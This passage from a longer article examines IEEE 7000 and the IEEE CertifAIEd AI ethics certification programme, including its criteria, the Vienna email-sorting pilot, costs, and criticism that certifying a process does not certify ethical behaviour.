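IEEE published the standard on 15 September 2021 and offers it as a free download. IEEE SA's *IEEE Standard Model Process for Addressing Ethical Concerns during System Design* (2021) still lists Hessami as chair of the working group, which has no active projects. In November 2022 the standard became an international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000, through a fast-track procedure for texts that a partner organisation has already finished. This gave it wider standing but did not test whether it works. IEEE states in its disclaimer that it does not independently check the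 soundness of judgements in its standards.

Most of the evidence about the method's results comes from people who developed or sell it. Spiekermann and Winkler reported that participants in three case studies identified an average of 16 to 19 values each, and that the method detected ten times as many potential harms as ordinary development. Those are good results for finding harms, but a team can find a harm and still fail to prevent it. The chief technology officer of Yoma, a UNICEF platform, told Spiekermann that the method would change 80–85% of how one designs a system, and that he would "definitely use it again".

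msg Plaut, an Austrian IT consultancy, used IEEE 7000 in workshops for a large private training provider that was getting a new business management system with an AI assistant. In IEEE Europe's *IEEE 7000 in practice*, the consultancy's Svenja Schröder said the workshops had revealed risks early and built trust with the provider's works council, which represents employees. The system was still in development, so she could not report how it had affected people.

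*The Value of Gen-AI Conversations* (2025) also applied the method to an existing product, analysing conversations with a career-counselling chatbot to identify the values at stake and link failures to particular features of the system. Bohr, Pautasso and Zimmermann (2025) published reflections from interviews on the making and early adoption of the standard, but Bohr appears to have been a member of the working group too. None of these studies compares finished products made with and without IEEE 7000, a comparison that would be much better evidence.

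The main criticism of the standard is that following a process does not make the outcome ethical. A company could consult a convenient selection of people, rank their values, complete the register and still release a harmful product. ISO/IEC/IEEE acknowledge that the standard gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms for fairness or privacy. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) argues that the standard offers rich design guidance but, unlike the EU's AI Act, is voluntary, so it may do little about large-scale harms. The standard is also expensive to follow, because changing an existing product often means rebuilding it and suppliers have to open their systems to inspection.

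Spiekermann and Winkler answer the main criticism by arguing that the requirements can contain testable thresholds and that the register shows whether the finished system met them. Havens had made a more modest claim in 2017, writing that a certified organisation could prove it had analysed people's values and taken care to design for them. He hoped that surveys and measures of well-being would later show whether users agreed.

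Both replies have some merit, but a company that meets its own thresholds has shown only that it kept its promises, which may have been poor ones. Railway engineers can eventually check their forecasts against accident records, as the European train control team did. To check the shop's app, someone would have to ask the customers and staff a year later whether it had treated them well.

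## The IEEE ethics certification programme and later work, 2018 to 2026

Outsiders can stop companies from setting themselves easy ethical targets by judging their products against shared criteria. IEEE launched a programme to do this in October 2018, while the IEEE 7000 group was still drafting. The Ethics Certification Program for Autonomous and Intelligent Systems (ECPAIS) produced the CertifAIEd brand and covers autonomous intelligent systems (AIS), IEEE's term for systems that learn or make decisions without a human approving each one.

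### Launch and officers

At the launch, IEEE (2018) named founding members including Accenture, the City of Vienna, Finland's Ministry of Finance and Vega Systems, Hessami's own firm. Hessami designed the scheme's certification process, so his firm's membership gave him a more direct interest in it than his biographies suggest. *Should we create a certification for AI ethics*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that only paying corporate members of the IEEE Standards Association could take part, although governments and charities could join on the same terms.

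Meeri Haataja, who led the ethics working group in Finland's national AI programme, chaired ECPAIS from its launch. IEEE (2020) named her as chair in March 2020. One conference page lists Hessami as chair, almost certainly by mistake. IEEE.tv dates his appointment as vice chair and process architect to 2018, probably in November, and he used both titles on his slides in July 2024. No source shows whether Haataja was still chair by then.

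As process architect, Hessami worked on how experts would develop the criteria and how assessors would apply them. He was also technical editor for at least three of the expert groups, each with a different chair. Nell Watson chaired the group on transparency, and Ozlem Ulgen the one on accountability, according to IEEE's *Ontological Specification for Ethical Accountability*. IEEE's *Ontological Specification for Ethical Privacy* (2022) names Patricia Shaw as chair of the privacy group. The criteria probably look so alike because Hessami edited them for each of these groups, even though the subject experts changed.

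The accountability group held 16 workshops to collect ideas. Its volunteers came from law, computer science, safety, auditing and other fields. By March 2020 the programme had finished its criteria for transparency, accountability and algorithmic bias, and it later added criteria for privacy.

### The transparency criteria

IEEE has published an outline of the criteria for each subject. In IEEE's *Ontological Specification for Ethical Transparency*, Watson's group divided transparency into six drivers and three inhibitors. The drivers are:

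- the organisation's governance, capability and maturity
- a clear and consistent account of how the system operates
- people's awareness that they are dealing with an AI
- confidence in how the system will behave
- accessible and fair ways to control the system and give feedback
- continued attention to transparency throughout the system's life

The inhibitors are hiding or disguising what the system does, worrying about legal liability, and protecting trade secrets. The group included them because practical pressures can stop people from acting on good intentions. A lender might want to explain its credit model, for example, but hold back because a competitor could copy it.

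These nine factors are the first of three levels of detail, and the published outline covers only that level. The accountability criteria have two levels.

Each factor leads to one or more ethical foundational requirements (EFRs), the criteria that an assessor checks. An EFR is either mandatory or recommended, and IEEE assigns it to one or more responsible parties. These can be the developer, the integrator who assembles the parts into a working system, the operator, the maintainer or the regulator, but not the people who use the system.

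One mandatory EFR, under awareness of AI, is that users can challenge a decision "effectively and efficiently". If a bank's AI refused someone a loan, for example, the bank would have to show the assessor how the applicant can challenge the refusal. Two related EFRs concern telling people that they are dealing with an AI and letting them opt out. For these, the bank would show what it tells applicants beforehand, how they acknowledge it, and how they can reach a human.

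The assessor looks for critical failings and gives a score from 1 to 5. The usual pass mark is 3, though a riskier item may need a higher score. The list of evidence for this factor does not include how many customers challenged a decision or how many of them succeeded. Unless the assessor asked for those figures, a bank could pass with a well-designed appeals process that never changes a decision.

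The number of EFRs that apply depends on whether the certification level is low, medium or high impact. A system that could injure people or harm their well-being must meet all of them. These levels resemble the safety integrity levels of railway engineering.

The published outline gives little idea of how the levels differ in practice. All 28 of its EFRs seem to apply to all five responsible parties, even at low impact. Read literally, the outline makes a regulator responsible for designing a system that behaves predictably. The unpublished levels presumably divide the work more sensibly.

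Another entry seems to be a drafting error. It makes the "presence of transparency-related legal cases" a mandatory requirement, while the evidence column asks for an absence of such cases. Even an absence of cases would be weak evidence, since a secretive company may avoid lawsuits because nobody knows what its product does.

### Comparison with Weighted Factors Analysis

The structure closely resembles that of Weighted Factors Analysis (WeFA), which Hessami had used to assess engineers' competence. Both have several levels of drivers and inhibitors and treat each factor as a smaller goal. IEEE calls the transparency factors "driver goals" and "inhibitory goals".

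Hessami's 2015 competence framework also had six drivers and three inhibitors, but the match is probably a coincidence. According to Hessami, the privacy criteria have seven drivers and five inhibitors, and the algorithmic bias criteria have six drivers and one inhibitor.

IEEE does not state that its method came from WeFA. The transparency specification refers to an "adopted methodology" without naming it, and neither its annexes nor the 26 entries in its bibliography mention WeFA. This is only weak evidence against a link, because IEEE describes the bibliography as a list of works for checking the criteria, which need not include the source of the method. Hessami had used WeFA for years before he became process architect and edited the specification, so the criteria very probably derive from WeFA.

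The published criteria leave out the weights, which are an important part of WeFA. IEEE bases the overall score on an "aggregate" of the smaller goals but gives no formula, which was also a weakness of the competence framework. The assessor separately checks for critical failings, which should prevent excellent paperwork in one area from making up for a serious fault in another.

Hessami's work on competence may also have influenced how IEEE approved assessors. Under an earlier version of the scheme, IEEE SA required candidates to take a four- or five-day course, pass an exam and then submit a "Case for Competence" for evaluation. The "Case for Competence" is similar to the file of evidence that Hessami and Moore proposed for engineers in 2007.

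### The four stages and the Vienna email system

A product goes through four stages: enquiry, ethics profiling, assessment and certification. The programme's first real test was a pilot with Wiener Stadtwerke, a utility and transport group owned by the City of Vienna. Dietmar Schabus, the group's data scientist, described the pilot in IEEE SA's *IEEE CertifAIEd Framework for AI Ethics Applied to the City of Vienna*.

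The system sorted emails to the customer service department of Wien Energie, the group's energy company. More than 1,000 arrived each day, and someone had to skim each one and assign it to one of about 15 categories. Even at less than 30 seconds per email, this took up one person's whole working day. The group trained the machine learning system on several hundred thousand emails that staff had already categorised. An employee still read every email and decided how to respond.

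During the enquiry stage, the developers and assessors agree on what the system does, whom it affects and what the assessment will cover. In Vienna, the company explained its system, data and aims to a panel of five IEEE experts.

In ethics profiling, assessors consider 26 values, such as dignity, trust and avoidance of discrimination. For each value they imagine specific situations in which the product could undermine or support it, then estimate the likelihood and severity of the effects, according to IEEE SA's *Inside the IEEE CertifAIEd Assessment Process*. This is a form of risk assessment that would be familiar to railway engineers. The Vienna panel rated the email system as low risk and chose accountability as the most relevant set of criteria.

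Assessment consists mostly of collecting and reviewing evidence. For a low-risk system that sorts emails, the panel gave Wiener Stadtwerke 43 accountability criteria, ranging from error analysis to the avoidance of "inaction, delay and indifference". The company replied with a 150-page Case for Ethics, in which it argued that the system was ethically sound and supplied evidence for each criterion. The document included software details, meeting minutes and organisation charts. A slide in the presentation by Neppel, Schabus and colleagues (2022), in *KI in der öffentlichen Verwaltung*, describes the effort as "einiges an Arbeit", or quite a bit of work.

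A certifier now independently reviews the case at the certification stage. In the pilot, the same panel seems to have both rated the risk and judged the evidence. The panel gave feedback on all 43 criteria, suggested improvements and concluded that the system deserved a certificate.

The low-risk rating seems reasonable, because a mistake would most likely send an email to the wrong team and make the customer wait longer. But the publicity made the certificate sound broader than it was. IEEE SA announced in *City of Vienna Earns IEEE AI Ethics Certification Mark* (2021) that Vienna was the first city in the world to earn the mark, although the certificate covered a single email sorter. Peter Weinelt, the city's deputy director general, linked the certificate to data protection, but the panel had applied the accountability criteria and not the privacy criteria.

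The pilot showed that a company could complete the process, but it is weaker evidence that the process catches bad systems. Vienna was a founding member of ECPAIS, and the account of the pilot comes from an employee of the company that received the certificate. Schabus did not give the system's error rate or say which improvements the panel had suggested.

### Six sets of criteria or four

According to Hessami's biography, the programme has six sets of criteria, but the product scheme has offered four since 2021: transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. The other two are almost certainly responsible governance and fairness, which Hessami listed among the programme's objectives in 2024.

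The governance criteria certainly exist. Neppel (2022), in slides for a university lecture, listed them among the certification topics, and Hessami's slides show their eight drivers and five inhibitors. The evidence for fairness criteria is weaker, because Hessami's slides list fairness as an objective but show no factors for it, and their summary of progress mentions only five finished sets. The group may have completed the fairness criteria later, or the biography may include them as work in progress.

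IEEE has not explained why the product scheme omits governance. The most likely reason is that governance describes an organisation better than a product. Its drivers include "sustainable reinvestment" and its inhibitors include partisanship, which would be hard to assess in a product such as an email sorter.

### The certificates in 2026

IEEE offers separate certificates for people and products. According to IEEE SA's *IEEE CertifAIEd Professional Certification*, applicants need at least a year's experience of using AI at work. They take a course, pass an exam and receive a certificate that lasts three years. With the self-study course, the total cost is $1,198 for IEEE members and $1,448 for others. In November 2026 the public register had about 240 entries, with a few people listed twice. Hessami and Watson were both on it.

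The number of certified products is unclear. IEEE SA's *IEEE CertifAIEd Product Certification* refers to a register of them but does not give a total.

In 2026 IEEE also introduced a cheaper option, described in IEEE SA's *What is the IEEE CertifAIEd Assessment Licensing & Product Registry Program*. A licensed assessor does a basic review, and the company pays $499 a year to list its product as "assessed with IEEE CertifAIEd". IEEE states that these reviews do not meet the requirements for full certification. Customers could easily miss the difference between "assessed" and "certified", especially since both carry the same brand name.

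Unlike IEEE 7000, the CertifAIEd criteria are not consensus standards, so a CertifAIEd mark does not mean that a product complies with IEEE 7000 or any other IEEE standard. IEEE prints "NOT AN IEEE STANDARD" in the transparency and accountability specifications and supplies both "with all faults".

IEEE also advertises the scheme as closely aligned with the EU's AI Act. Certification may help a company prepare for the Act, but it does not prove compliance. Under the Act, companies can gain a legal presumption of compliance by following harmonised European standards, and the CertifAIEd criteria do not have that status.

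### Good process and good behaviour

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, objected to the programme as soon as it began. "You simply cannot certify ethics," Calo wrote in 2018, arguing that a certificate would give cover to companies that wanted to avoid dealing with AI's real effects on society. Calo wanted governments to set the limits by law, as they do in health, energy and finance.

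Calo also pointed to the record of privacy certificates. The US Federal Trade Commission had taken action against TRUSTe, which certified companies' privacy practices, for failing to carry out the yearly checks it had promised. Repeat checks matter even more for AI, because retraining a system after certification can change how it behaves. IEEE renews professional certificates every three years, but it does not mention an expiry date or repeat assessment in its descriptions of the product scheme.

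The main criticism of IEEE 7000 also applies to CertifAIEd, since a certificate is better evidence of a careful process than of a system's good behaviour. On its European site, IEEE itself describes the product certificate as an assessment of "ethics governance" during a system's design and implementation. Much of the Vienna evidence concerned governance, including strategy papers and descriptions of people's roles.

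Beyond paperwork, the transparency specification also calls for accuracy figures, records of unexpected behaviour, audits over time and, where relevant, interviews with clients. These could reveal a product that behaves badly. But the published outline sets no minimum accuracy, so much depends on the assessor's judgement.

Havens, the director of the Global Initiative, replied to Calo that companies would not certify themselves. Havens said that "ethics" here meant accountability more than morals or cultural values. The aim was to ask whether a company was building what it had said it would, and to help it notice unintended harm. Havens answered the point about the need for laws by saying that certification and regulation could coexist, since lawmakers often refer to standards.

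This defence is sensible, but it supports a narrower claim than the phrase "ethics certification" suggests. A customer who sees the mark will probably assume that the product treats people well, not just that its maker kept its word and looked for problems. IEEE concedes in the transparency specification that certification cannot cover every possibility and may go out of date as technology, law and culture change.

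There is still a good case for imperfect certificates. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising a survey of seven certification programmes that included ECPAIS, noted that outsiders can find it difficult or impossible to tell how biased a model is. A certificate gives them some information and gives companies a reason to improve. Hessami's earlier argument for relying on process and competence also supports certification, but it is strongest when a system has no track record. The Vienna sorter could have been checked against a year of misdirected emails, and customers would have learned more from a published count of them than from the certificate.

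### Community of Practice, P7801 and *Safer Agentic AI*

Hessami also founded and chairs the AI Community of Practice, an international group of experts that researches AI technologies. It publishes its results for regulators, governments, businesses and others under Creative Commons licences, which allow free sharing. He also chairs IEEE project P7801, a "Recommended Practice for Technical Knowledge Commons". Unlike a full IEEE standard, a recommended practice gives advice rather than requirements. The title suggests a shared store of technical knowledge, but Hessami's IEEE.tv biography does not describe what P7801 will recommend. That biography is the only source for both the project and the Community of Practice.

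Hessami and Watson wrote *Safer Agentic AI*, a book about AI systems that plan and carry out tasks. Wien Energie's certified system only chose a category for each customer email, but an agent might answer the email, change the customer's tariff and issue a refund. Its mistakes could cost customers money before any employee had read the email. The publisher, Kogan Page, lists the book on Hessami's author page without reviews or a summary of its proposals.
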